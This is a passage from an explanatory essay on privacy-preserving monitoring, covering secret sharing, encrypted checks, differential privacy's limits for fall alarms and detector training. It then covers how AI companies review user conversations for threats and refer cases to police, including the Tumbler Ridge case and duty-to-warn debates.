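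Homomorphic encryption suits the woman with diabetes much better than it suits an inspector. If the factory alone can decrypt the verdict, it can hide violations from the inspector. In the road example, Waga and colleagues give the key to a digital road sign, which then warns the driver. But anyone with that key could decrypt the cars' positions if they obtained the encrypted data, so drivers have to trust that the sign's operator and the server's operator do not work together.

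### Splitting a number among three computers

Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues made checks much faster in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (2026) by dividing the monitor's job among several computers. With *secret sharing*, each computer gets a piece of the data that means nothing by itself.

In the simplest example, the system splits a number from 0 to 255 into three shares that add up to it *modulo* 256, which means that counting returns to 0 after 255. Suppose 200 type A employees are in the building. The operator's computer picks 77 and 158 at random and calculates the third share, 221, because 77 + 158 + 221 = 456 = 200 + 256. Someone who sees only 77 and 158 learns nothing about the total, because the third share could make it any number from 0 to 255.

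Now three more employees enter, and the operator splits the number 3 in the same way. Each monitoring computer adds its new share to its old one.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees inside | 77 | 158 | 221 | 200 |
| New arrivals | 10 | 240 | 9 | 3 |
| New total | 87 | 142 | 230 | 203 |

The three computers have updated the count without exchanging any messages, and none of them can read it.

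Multiplication is harder. The product of two shared numbers *x* and *y* includes terms such as the first computer's share of *x* times the second computer's share of *y*, which neither can calculate alone. A standard solution uses two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all prepared and split into shares beforehand. The computers reveal only *e* = *x* − *a* and *f* = *y* − *b*. Since *a* and *b* are random, these differences say nothing about *x* and *y*. The computers can then calculate their shares of the product from

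*xy* = *c* + *eb* + *fa* + *ef*.

To compare two numbers, the computers also have to exchange messages, because they first convert their shares into bits.

This is why some rules take less computation than others. The employee rule needs only additions and one comparison, however many doors there are. A round took 0.070 seconds with 10 doors and 0.177 seconds with 1,000. A blood sugar rule took 0.078 seconds. The lock rule needs separate logic for every lock, so its time rose from 0.16 seconds with 100 locks to 1.27 seconds with 1,000. The computers also need random numbers prepared in advance, which included 400,500 multiplication triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) in the test with 1,000 doors.

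The speed comes from a stronger assumption about trust. Karimi and colleagues say in some passages that at least one of the monitor's computers must be honest, and in others that the majority must be. With three computers, the first version would protect the data even if two of them pooled their shares, but the second would not. The experiments used the second version, so the example with 77, 158 and 221 is more secure than the set-up that produced the timings.

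It matters a great deal who runs the three computers, because a regulator, a trade union and an insurer have less reason to collude than three departments of the same regulator.

### Turning delay into distance

In the robot cell example, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so each second of delay adds 2.6 metres to the protective separation distance. The table shows the distance each measured time would add if a robot had to wait for a check of similar difficulty before it started to brake.

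| Method and rule | Time per check | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, employees at 10 doors | 0.07 s | 0.18 m |
| Secret sharing, blood sugar | 0.08 s | 0.20 m |
| Secret sharing, employees at 1,000 doors | 0.18 s | 0.46 m |
| Homomorphic encryption, distance between cars | 0.51 s | 1.3 m |
| Garbled circuits, recording of ten samples | about 1 s | about 2.6 m |
| Garbled circuits, hidden employee or lock rule | at least 18 s | at least 47 m |

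Karimi and colleagues also give at least 18 seconds for the last row, but for 1,536-bit numbers, while Henzinger and colleagues made the original measurements for 1,024-bit numbers.

A delay of 0.07 seconds would increase the distance in the robot example from 1.21 to 1.39 metres and the area of a circular stopping zone by about a third. A factory might accept that, but adding 47 metres would make the robot useless in most buildings.

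The real distances would be longer. The published times are averages, while the distance formula needs the longest possible delay. Henzinger and colleagues also ran both parties on one computer, so their times don't include network delay. Someone who steps into the zone just after a reading is not detected until the next one. If each round starts only when the last one has finished, a round of 0.07 seconds can mean a delay of 0.14 seconds, or 0.36 metres.

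The robot doesn't have to wait for an encrypted check. Its own controller can read the laser scanner directly and stop the robot at once, while the slower check proves to the inspector that it did. Even an 18-second delay would then do no harm. Encryption delays the alarm itself only when whoever has to raise it isn't allowed to see the data, as with the company that checks blood sugar. This kind of delay would hardly matter for a fall alarm, because a nurse takes much longer than a second to arrive.

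The arrangement with an inspector also leaves the raw data with the factory, so the workers gain privacy from the inspector but not from their employer, who probably worries them more. The woman with diabetes gains more, because her own device encrypts the readings before anyone else receives them.

All of these experiments used numbers or simple events, not pictures. Before an encrypted check can start, ordinary software has to turn a camera's view into something like "person at 1.4 metres". Recognising a person takes millions of multiplications, and in one of the two encryption schemes that Waga and colleagues combined, a single multiplication of two 16-bit numbers takes more than a few seconds. For now, the most revealing data is likely to stay unencrypted inside the sensor or the company's computer.

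### If someone cheats

Most of these methods assume that the parties are *semi-honest*, meaning they follow the procedure but may try to learn more from the messages they receive.

| Method | Who learns the result | Assumption about honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Banno and colleagues | The monitored side | The server follows the procedure, but the monitored side may cheat |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The monitor | Both sides follow the procedure |
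| Koll and colleagues | Both sides | Both sides follow the procedure |
| Karimi and colleagues | Both sides | Everyone follows the procedure, and in the experiments no two monitoring computers pool their data |

The assumption is a serious weakness for inspections, because an operator with something to hide has a reason to cheat. With garbled circuits, the operator prepares the locked truth tables, so a dishonest factory could put S0 in all four rows. The inspector would then see 0 even while the robot was moving towards someone.

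Henzinger and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an operator who cheats risks being caught in every round. If the chance of being caught were 10% per round, an operator who cheated in 50 rounds would have a 99.5% chance of being caught at least once. Karimi and colleagues describe stronger protection, in which the computers commit to their shares in advance and attach codes that expose any later change. This protection takes more time and more messages, which their timings do not include.

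Even these measures do not show that the original data was true. If a type B employee slips in behind a colleague without using a badge, the encrypted check will run correctly but use the wrong counts. Banno and colleagues' protection against a cheating client keeps the company's rule secret but does not stop the client from sending invented readings. A sealed sensor that signs its own readings would make the data harder to alter, but it would still miss anyone who enters without using a badge.

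### What one bit cannot tell

When the flag turns to 1 in the third round, the inspector knows when the violation happened but not who left, which door they used, or why. That may be enough to send someone to the building, but it is not enough for an investigation.

The operator could keep ordinary records and send the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of them in every round. After an accident, the inspector could demand the records and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed them. The data would stay private unless something went wrong. But the operator would have to store it, so the workers would lose the protection of immediate deletion.

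The check also misses any hazard that the rule doesn't mention. If a gas leak made everyone in the building unconscious, the two counts would stay the same and the flag would remain 0. A guard watching the entrance on video might notice that nobody was coming out. Keeping the rule secret makes such gaps harder to find, because the people who know the building best can't point them out.

Finally, the flag can reveal personal information. In an office with one employee of each type, an inspector who sees a flag of 1 learns that the type A employee is out and the type B employee is alone inside. The cryptographic guarantee only stops the inspector from learning more than the result, so it doesn't prevent this inference. Limiting what the results reveal requires a different kind of protection. For example, *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) adds random noise at selected points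 in the calculation.

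## Adding noise to monitoring data

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published results to limit how much they can reveal about any one person. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it. It works well for statistics about many people but poorly for alarms about a single person.

Suppose a ward publishes the number of falls each month. Let *D* be its records and *D*′ the same records with one fall removed. A publishing procedure *K* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

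P(*K*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*K*(*D*′) is in *S*).

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. With an epsilon of 0.1, a result can be at most about 1.11 times as likely with the fall as without it. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is about 2.72 times.

The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the published figures, which is the furthest that one change in the records can move them:

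Δ = the largest possible value of |*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D*′)|.

If the ward publishes several figures, Δ is the sum of the changes in all of them. The *Laplace mechanism* adds random noise *x* to each figure. The probability density of *x* is proportional to *e*^(−|*x*|/*b*), where *b* = Δ/ε. Changing the true figures by a total of Δ changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^(Δ/*b*), which equals *e*^ε.

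One fall changes the ward's count by 1, so with an epsilon of 1 the average error is also 1, and 95% of errors are smaller than 3. With an epsilon of 0.1, the average error would be 10.

### Noise in a monitor that keeps running

A monitor publishes results repeatedly, often from the same data. In *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring*, Finkbeiner and Scheerer describe a tool that reads a monitor's specification, works out how far the effect of one input can spread through it, and automatically adds the noise needed for differential privacy.

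One example is a service that collects feedback. Each user gives a score from 1 to 6 and a confidence of −1, 0 or 1, which the monitor combines into a rating from 0 to 17. One user can therefore change a rating by up to 17. Every day, the monitor calculates the average rating over the last three days. A rating from Monday counts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so the sensitivity rises to 3 × 17 = 51.

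With an epsilon of 1, noise of that size would obscure an average that always lies between 0 and 17. But the method treats the number of ratings as public, so a monitor could add the noise to the three-day total and then divide by that number. The typical error in the average would be about 0.05 with 1,000 ratings and about 5 with 10.

The monitor publishes only the lowest and highest daily averages so far. The tool adds noise to the daily averages rather than to these records, because one rating could affect the records forever and no finite amount of noise added to them would be enough. Anything the monitor calculates from the noisy averages is as private as the averages themselves, however often it publishes the result.

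In general, every route from a private input to a public output has to pass through exactly one point where the tool adds noise. Several sets of points usually qualify, and none is best for every output. Finkbeiner and Scheerer offer four rules for choosing:

- add noise to the inputs
- add it as late as possible
- add it just after the first sum or average
- add it in as few places as possible

All four methods give the same privacy guarantee. Adding noise to the inputs works best when each time step contains a single value, but it quickly becomes the worst choice as more people contribute, because each value adds its own error.

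Longer windows need more noise because each value appears in more results. The tool reduces the noise needed by arranging sums in a tree. It adds noise once to each partial sum, such as the totals for days 1 and 2, days 3 and 4, and all four days, and then reuses these noisy sums. The total for the first five days is the noisy four-day sum plus the noisy figure for day 5. In a four-second window that updates every second, each value enters three noisy sums instead of four. The saving grows with time. In a running total over 1,024 days, a value from the first day would appear in all 1,024 published totals, but in only 11 sums in the tree.

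Finkbeiner and Scheerer also tested the tool on an app in which passengers report their bus trips and see how crowded each line usually is. They invented data for a university bus, a city bus and a night bus, and ran the monitor 1,500 times with an epsilon of 1. The noisy figures closely matched the true ones during the day. At night, when few people travelled, they varied more from run to run but were still fairly close. Real passengers might report false trips, or too few trips for this to work.

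### Why noise hides the emergency

Now imagine two records of the same night that are identical except that in one of them a woman falls. If a detector sees only differentially private data, its alarm is a result like any other, so the definition applies to it:

P(alarm with the fall) ≤ *e*^ε × P(alarm without the fall).

If the added noise provides differential privacy for whether a person fell, the detection rate can be at most *e*^ε times the false alarm rate. With an epsilon of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 2.7% of falls. Catching 90% at the same false alarm rate requires an epsilon of at least ln 90, or about 4.5.

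| False alarm rate | Highest detection rate with an epsilon of 1 | Lowest epsilon that allows 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 6.8 |
| 0.00126% | 0.0034% | 11.2 |

The last row uses the false alarm rate that Li and colleagues measured for their fall detector in four homes. A usable home alarm would therefore need an epsilon so large that the noise hides almost nothing. Better software cannot lower that epsilon, because the limit applies to every method of analysing the noisy data.

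*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved this limit for anyone who tries to work out from published data which of two people is in a database. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) showed the converse, that data is differentially private if every possible test obeys this limit and a matching one with the two kinds of error swapped. Differential privacy therefore means that nobody can test reliably for one person's data. A fall alarm is such a test, so any epsilon that lets a nurse notice the fall would let everyone else with the same data notice it too.

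Allowing more false alarms helps only up to a point. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, show that at least one of a detector's two error rates, for misses and for false alarms, must be at least 1/(1 + *e*^ε). With an epsilon of 1, that is 27%, so the best detector with equal error rates would miss 27% of falls and raise an alarm in 27% of harmless cases. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the 2020 US census, points out that some methods of adding noise make detection even less accurate than this limit allows.

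If a fall lasts for several readings, a monitor may be able to detect it more reliably than the limit for a single reading allows, but only because the privacy guarantee covers each reading separately. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so five readings with an epsilon of 1 each give a total of 5, and the highest possible detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1% rises to 99.3%. With a total epsilon of 5, the noise barely hides the fall as a whole.

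### Exact alarms and noisy statistics

A care home could send the exact alarm to a trusted carer and add noise only to what it publishes. Finkbeiner and Scheerer's tool fits this arrangement because it is designed for a trusted monitor and protects only the outputs that someone has marked as public. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding unusual individuals and protecting their privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and similarly proposes publishing noisy counts of unusual cases instead.

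Noise matters less in larger groups. With an epsilon of 1, an error of 3 would make a ward's monthly count of four falls almost meaningless, but it would be less than 1% of 400 harsh-braking events in a truck fleet and less than 0.1% of 4,000 falls in a city. Rare events remain a problem even in large groups. If a fleet has one fatal crash a year, the published figure cannot reliably show whether there were none, one or two.

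Publishing more detail also makes each figure less accurate. A ward that breaks down the same falls by room, by hour and by cause has to divide its epsilon among three tables, which triples the noise in each.

This arrangement protects residents from people who read the statistics, but not from the staff who receive the alarms. Some researchers have tried to protect most people from the alarm's recipients too, by not protecting everyone equally. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015) describes searches of social networks for a targeted group that give everyone else a formal privacy guarantee. In tests on real network data, these searches found almost as many targets as searches without privacy protection.

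Asif and colleagues propose *sensitive privacy*, which uses the data to determine whom to protect. In their main example, a record is unusual if few others resemble it. People whose records are normal, or would become normal if a few records were added or removed, get the full privacy guarantee. The more unusual a record is, the less protection it gets and the more accurately the system can flag it.

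This suits a fall alarm, since someone who has fallen usually wants to be found. But people who behave unusually are not always in danger. A resident who reads until four every morning would get less privacy than her neighbours, though she is just as safe.

### One detour or every commute

Even the published statistics may reveal more than people expect, because Finkbeiner and Scheerer's guarantee covers one event at a time. They explain that it can hide a single detour in a person's car but not the daily commute. In a warehouse, it could hide one long break but not a back problem that makes a worker stop every afternoon. The guarantee also protects only an event's content, not its timing, so the fact that someone submitted a report at 3 a.m. stays visible.

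Repeated falls by one person are also harder to hide. In the Japanese care home, six residents had 74 falls between them. Noise that hides one fall would not hide that a resident falls often. If one person could fall up to 20 times in a month, hiding all of that person's falls would require 20 times as much noise, with an average error of 20 falls at an epsilon of 1.

A stricter version of the method hides any run of up to *w* consecutive inputs. This matters for data such as satellite positions, where each reading is close to the last, so noise meant for one reading hides too little. In the worst case, the noise grows in proportion to *w*, so hiding ten minutes of readings taken once a second could require 600 times as much noise as hiding a single reading.

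The alternative is to summarise the data before adding noise. One monitor could turn raw positions into separate trips, and a second could add noise to statistics about those trips. If the first monitor passes on only one summary per person, the guarantee covers everything that person did. This loses detail, since a single figure for a driver's whole month cannot show which days the driver was tired.

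### Noise while training a detector

*Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) distinguishes between adding noise to people's data as it is collected, to statistics calculated from that data, and to the training of a detector. Adding noise during training protects the people whose recordings were used to train a fall detector. Without that noise, someone who examines the finished detector might be able to work out whether a particular recording was in the training data. No noise is added to the readings from the person being monitored, so the limit on detecting that person's fall doesn't apply. But noise in training can make the detector less accurate for everyone.

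Software learns by repeatedly adjusting itself to small batches of examples. The standard method for protecting the privacy of those examples limits how much each one can affect an adjustment, then adds noise. This harms the detection of falls most, because falls are usually rarer than harmless movements. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (Sana, 2026) therefore uses less noise for batches with many falls. The table shows F1-scores on three public collections of recordings from wearable sensors and phones.

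| Collection | No noise | Sana's chosen setting | Most noise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 0.933 | 0.870 at epsilon 35.1 (−0.063) | 0.72 at epsilon 1.3 (about −0.21) |
| UP-Fall | 0.81 | 0.82 at epsilon 26.7 (+0.01) | 0.01 to 0.02 at epsilon 6.7 (about −0.8) |
| MobiAct | 0.861 | 0.831 at epsilon 12.2 (−0.030) | 0.72 at epsilon 2.1 (about −0.14) |

The standard method scored lower, at 0.837, 0.735 and 0.756, with epsilons of 65.6, 53.4 and 12.0. On MobiAct, Sana's version caught 89% of falls, compared with 85% for the detector trained without noise, but it raised more false alarms.

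The losses look small mainly because the chosen settings guarantee so little privacy. Even an epsilon of 12.2 allows a result to be about 200,000 times as probable with one example in the data as without it. Sana acknowledges that epsilons above 10 fall short of strict standards and gives 3 to 5 as a goal, but the UP-Fall detector was already useless at 6.7.

The actual protection is probably weaker still. Sana limits the average influence of each batch instead of the influence of each example, so one unusual example can have more influence than the calculation assumes. The calculation also treats every batch as if it received the largest amount of noise, although batches with many falls get less. The epsilons in the table are therefore better read as labels for amounts of noise than as privacy guarantees.

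Researchers can check such claims by attacking the finished software. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes audits that measure how often an attack succeeds and calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with that success rate. An audit can disprove a claimed guarantee, but the guarantee may still be false if the attack fails, because a better attack might succeed.

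The guarantee also protects single examples rather than volunteers. In SisFall, 38 people contributed 4,505 recordings, about 119 each, and the software cuts every recording into one-second pieces. A volunteer can appear in thousands of pieces, so hiding one piece does little to protect that person.

All three collections are public and contain only simulated falls, so the noise protects nobody's privacy in these tests. It would matter if a care home trained a detector on its own residents' data. But a home might have only a few dozen real falls to train on, and noise strong enough to hide any one of them could also hide the patterns they share.

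## Reviewing conversations with AI models for signs of danger

Adding enough random noise to data to protect each person's privacy would also hide a user who is planning an attack, so AI companies that look for such users examine what people wrote. Software scans the conversations, employees read some of those it flags, and the company occasionally contacts the police. But people also write violent things in jokes, in novels and in anger, and a reviewer usually has only the text to judge whether someone is dangerous.

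### From a message to the police

Much of the protection comes from the AI model's own answers. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to help plan violence and to direct people in distress to crisis services, and no employee has to read anything for this to work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens beyond that:

1. Software examines what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which can weigh up a longer passage.
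2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, bans the user or passes the case on.
4. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

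OpenAI looks beyond single messages because some dangers only become clear over a long conversation, or over several. The reviewer can then make a better-informed judgement, but a stranger may end up reading a great deal of someone's private writing because of one alarming sentence. Users can appeal against a ban and may get their account back, but an appeal can't undo a visit from the police.

Anthropic's process looks similar from the outside. In *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Florida arrest report that describes automatic monitoring for key phrases and threatening content, followed by human review of the most severe messages. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

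The companies' published rules differ in what they allow. The table draws on OpenAI's account of its process, its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), and the Anthropic policies quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Constantin and Dellinger, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company contacts the police itself | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person or to property |
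| The police ask for data | Valid legal process, or an emergency with danger of death or serious injury | Valid legal process, or an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death |

Anthropic's rule for contacting the police is broader than OpenAI's. It covers property, doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and refers to "any person", which could include a user who is a danger only to themselves. But OpenAI applies its rule flexibly, so a user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

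OpenAI has also changed its wording. In 2025, according to Futurism, it wrote that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In its 2026 text, OpenAI omits "serious physical" and states that it does notify the police. But OpenAI is describing its own practice, and it can change the wording again.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations for human review months earlier. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, citing CBS News, reports that OpenAI banned the account in 2025 but did not tell the police because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for referral.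 After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry".

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had video of its distracted operator, but nobody seems to have watched it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, read the warning and decided what to do about it. The software had already identified the right person, so better software would not have changed the outcome.

The ban may even have made her harder to watch. OpenAI told the Canadian government later in February that she had opened a second account, and that under its revised criteria it would have referred the first one to the police. Banning someone removes a tool that might help them plan an attack, but it also ends the conversation in which they were revealing the plan. The user can switch to another company's AI model, and that company's reviewers won't know about the earlier warning. OpenAI now tries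 to find banned users' other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, which requires it to recognise people it has already banned.

oracore.dev argues that OpenAI should drop the "imminent and credible" test and alert the police sooner. One terrible case can't settle this. We would also need to know how many other users OpenAI banned for similar conversations in 2025, and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 did, a lower threshold would have sent the police to 999 people who did nothing, though some of them might have welcomed help. If one in five did, the old threshold was indefensible.

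AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that OpenAI employees have raised internal alarms about other users whose violent plans the company did not pass on. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence that the problem went beyond one account.

### Three people Anthropic reported

Anthropic has recently contacted the authorities about several users. At least three of these users' conversations reached the police between August and early October, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. The table describes two of Anthropic's reports from that period and a later one from South Korea, which Moon (2026) covers in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*.

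| | San Francisco | Florida | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | In August, that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target | On 26 September, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a day later that she had a new gun | On 24 November, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters |
| Delay | Nearly four days until Anthropic told the police | Four days until the felony charge | Eight days until police came to his home |
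| Result | No arrest or charge by 4 September | Arrest at home | Police found no explosives and have not booked him |
| The user's explanation | He was joking | She uses AI like a diary | He was angry and swore as a joke |

The Florida woman is charged under a state law against written threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The account of her messages comes from the arrest report, so it remains an allegation until a court decides.

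A threat typed to an AI model may not be a threat in the legal sense. The sheriff's office would not have seen the threat if Anthropic had not passed it on. Because the man in the Korean case made his threats in a private conversation, police there are still considering whether they can charge him.

None of the three reports is known to have prevented an attack, though they haven't been proven false alarms, since someone who had meant a threat would also have reason to call it a joke once the police were involved. Threats against AI companies can be serious. Brinsa notes that, days after the San Francisco messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

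The delays seem too long for an emergency. In San Francisco, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic contacted the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. Someone with a rifle and a plan could have acted over the weekend. A company that reads private messages to prevent imminent violence needs staff on duty who can decide within hours, including at weekends. Otherwise users lose privacy and the public gains little protection. In the Korean case, Anthropic reported the messages immediately. Most of the delay came afterwards, as the request passed from the FBI to the Korean police, who had to trace the man's internet address.

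Tracing a user can also identify the wrong person. Futurism raises the possibility of *swatting*, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. A reviewer who has only the conversation may not notice the impersonation.

Anthropic told the San Francisco police about the threat but declined to show them the messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, criticises it for reporting someone's speech and then withholding the evidence. Withholding the text limits what the police learn about the user, but it makes them rely on the company's summary. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", while he reportedly said he had the chief executive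 "in his sights". An officer deciding whether to arrive with weapons drawn needs the exact words. A company could send the threatening messages and a few lines around them, and keep the rest private unless a court orders its release.

In two of the three cases, Anthropic was also the target, so it was judging how dangerous a threat was while having its own staff to protect. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic's security team tracks "persons of interest" over time and monitors protests near its executives, and warns that this could turn into surveillance of critics. The article gives no evidence that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists, but a company could reduce suspicion of this by having an outsider review referrals about threats against the company.

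### What happens with a billion users

Planned violence is extremely rare among the users of a large AI service, so even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a service has a billion weekly users and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning serious violence, though the true number is unknown. Suppose the software flags 90% of these people and only 0.1% of everyone else. A reviewer then passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, and an investigator does the same with the cases the reviewer passes on.

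| Each week | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by a reviewer | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Referred to the police | 729 | about 100 | 88% |

If the police received every flag, fewer than one in 1,000 would concern a real plan. After two rounds of human review, 88% of the flags that reach the police concern a real plan. But the reviewers drop 171 of the 900 real cases that the software found, as OpenAI's staff did with the Tumbler Ridge account. The police still visit about 100 harmless people a week, or 5,200 a year.

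Most of the loss of privacy falls on people the company never reports. In this example, employees read the conversations of a million harmless users every week. At five minutes per user, that would take more than 2,000 full-time employees. The company could ask them to work faster, but they would then have less time to notice that a threat comes from a character in a short story.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% per user also requires a much lower rate per message. If each user sends 100 messages a week, the software can misjudge no more than about one harmless message in 100,000.

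The 88% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If only ten users a week were planning serious violence, the same process would refer about seven of them along with the 100 harmless people, and 93% of referrals would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that investigators make different mistakes from reviewers, but both read the same text, and a joke that reviewers mistake for a threat may well fool investigators too. If investigators passed on 10% of the harmless cases instead of 1%, the police would receive 1,000 wrong referrals a week, and even with 1,000 real plotters only 42% of referrals would be right. Another reading of the same text therefore helps less than a new fact, such as whether the user owns a gun, which the police can often check but a company usually can't.

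### Suicidal users need a different response

Signs of suicidal crisis are much more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week. The estimates are rough because OpenAI's detection methods are imperfect.

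The same software, which catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, would flag about 1.35 million people in suicidal crisis and one million others each week. So 57% of the flags would be right, a far better rate than for violence. But reviewing them all at five minutes each would take almost 4,900 full-time reviewers, and no emergency service could visit over a million people a week.

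An automatic response makes more sense for most of these users. If ChatGPT shows a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it, the mistake causes only brief irritation, and no one else has to learn what the person wrote. The quality of the reply then matters a great deal. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how its models should respond to conversations about self-harm.

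The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025) reports that OpenAI was not then referring suicidal users to the police, to protect their privacy. OpenAI's 2026 standard for referral also mentions only harm to others. In April 2026, the company announced that adults could name a trusted contact in advance, whom OpenAI can notify if the user seems to need support. This option falls between a crisis line and the police. It lets users choose when they are probably well enough to do so, but it can't help someone who has nobody to name.

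### A duty to warn

Some people want companies to have a duty to report dangerous users. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes a letter that 21 American prosecutors sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. The prosecutors want humans to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police.

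Some of the prosecutors' other requests wouldn't require anyone to read users' conversations. They want the AI model to enter a crisis mode when a user who is interested in guns shows violent or suicidal intent, and the user shouldn't be able to undo it by calling the conversation role play. This would frustrate a few crime novelists, but it wouldn't reveal anything about them. The prosecutors also want each company to publish its firearm safety rules in one place and keep auditing them.

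The idea of a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a student in California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The reasoning seems to apply to an AI company whose reviewer has read a similar threat. But the reviewer has never met the user and has perhaps a few minutes to decide, whereas a therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant and can see him again next week.

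A legal duty would also change what companies do in doubtful cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted by Common Dreams, says companies already risk significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects this pressure to make them report people they know they shouldn't. If the law punishes a missed attack but not a mistaken report, a careful company will report almost everyone it has doubts about. In the example above, that could mean referring all 10,000 harmless people whom reviewers passed on, instead of about 100. A better rule would protect companies that made a reasonable decision, whether or not they reported someone, and require them to record their reasons.

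### Conversations like those with a doctor or lawyer

Others want conversations with AI models to have the same protection as those with a doctor or a lawyer. Altman argued for this in September 2025, saying that people now bring the same kinds of problems to AI. The Florida woman said she used Claude as a diary, which suggests that some users already assume they have this protection.

This proposal could coexist with a duty to warn. Legal privilege mainly prevents courts and opposing lawyers from obtaining a conversation. It would stop a former spouse from demanding someone's chat history in a custody dispute, but it wouldn't stop the company's own software from scanning it. Confidentiality rules for doctors and therapists also have exceptions for serious danger, and Altman wanted to keep one for threats to someone's life. So a law could shield nearly all conversations from outsiders and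 still let a company report a credible plan to kill. But it could not guarantee users that nobody will ever read what they write.

### Whether people in distress stop talking

The fear that reporting will discourage people who need help from speaking openly has some support, though the evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment by Ford and colleagues, 562 high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, 72% said they would be willing to return, compared with 62% when the doctor explained its limits. The experiment measured only stated intentions, and real patients may behave differently.

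*Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%. The laws may have led patients to stop mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists to avoid patients who seemed dangerous, so that fewer people got treatment that could have prevented a killing. Other differences between the states could explain part of the increase, but the result is good reason to doubt that more reporting always means less violence.

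The effect might be weaker with AI models, because many users don't know that anyone can read their messages. Safety can't depend on that ignorance, since more people learn to keep quiet each time an arrest makes the news. People with a serious plan have the strongest reason to learn, and they may move to an AI model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. Monitoring would then find mainly impulsive people who make open threats, as all three of the users Anthropic reported did.

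A company could look for this effect using only weekly totals of conversations about suicide or violence, by checking whether they fall after a publicised arrest. The totals could not show what happened to the people who stopped raising these subjects, though, and a drop might also mean that fewer people were in distress.

### Alerts to parents and guesses about age

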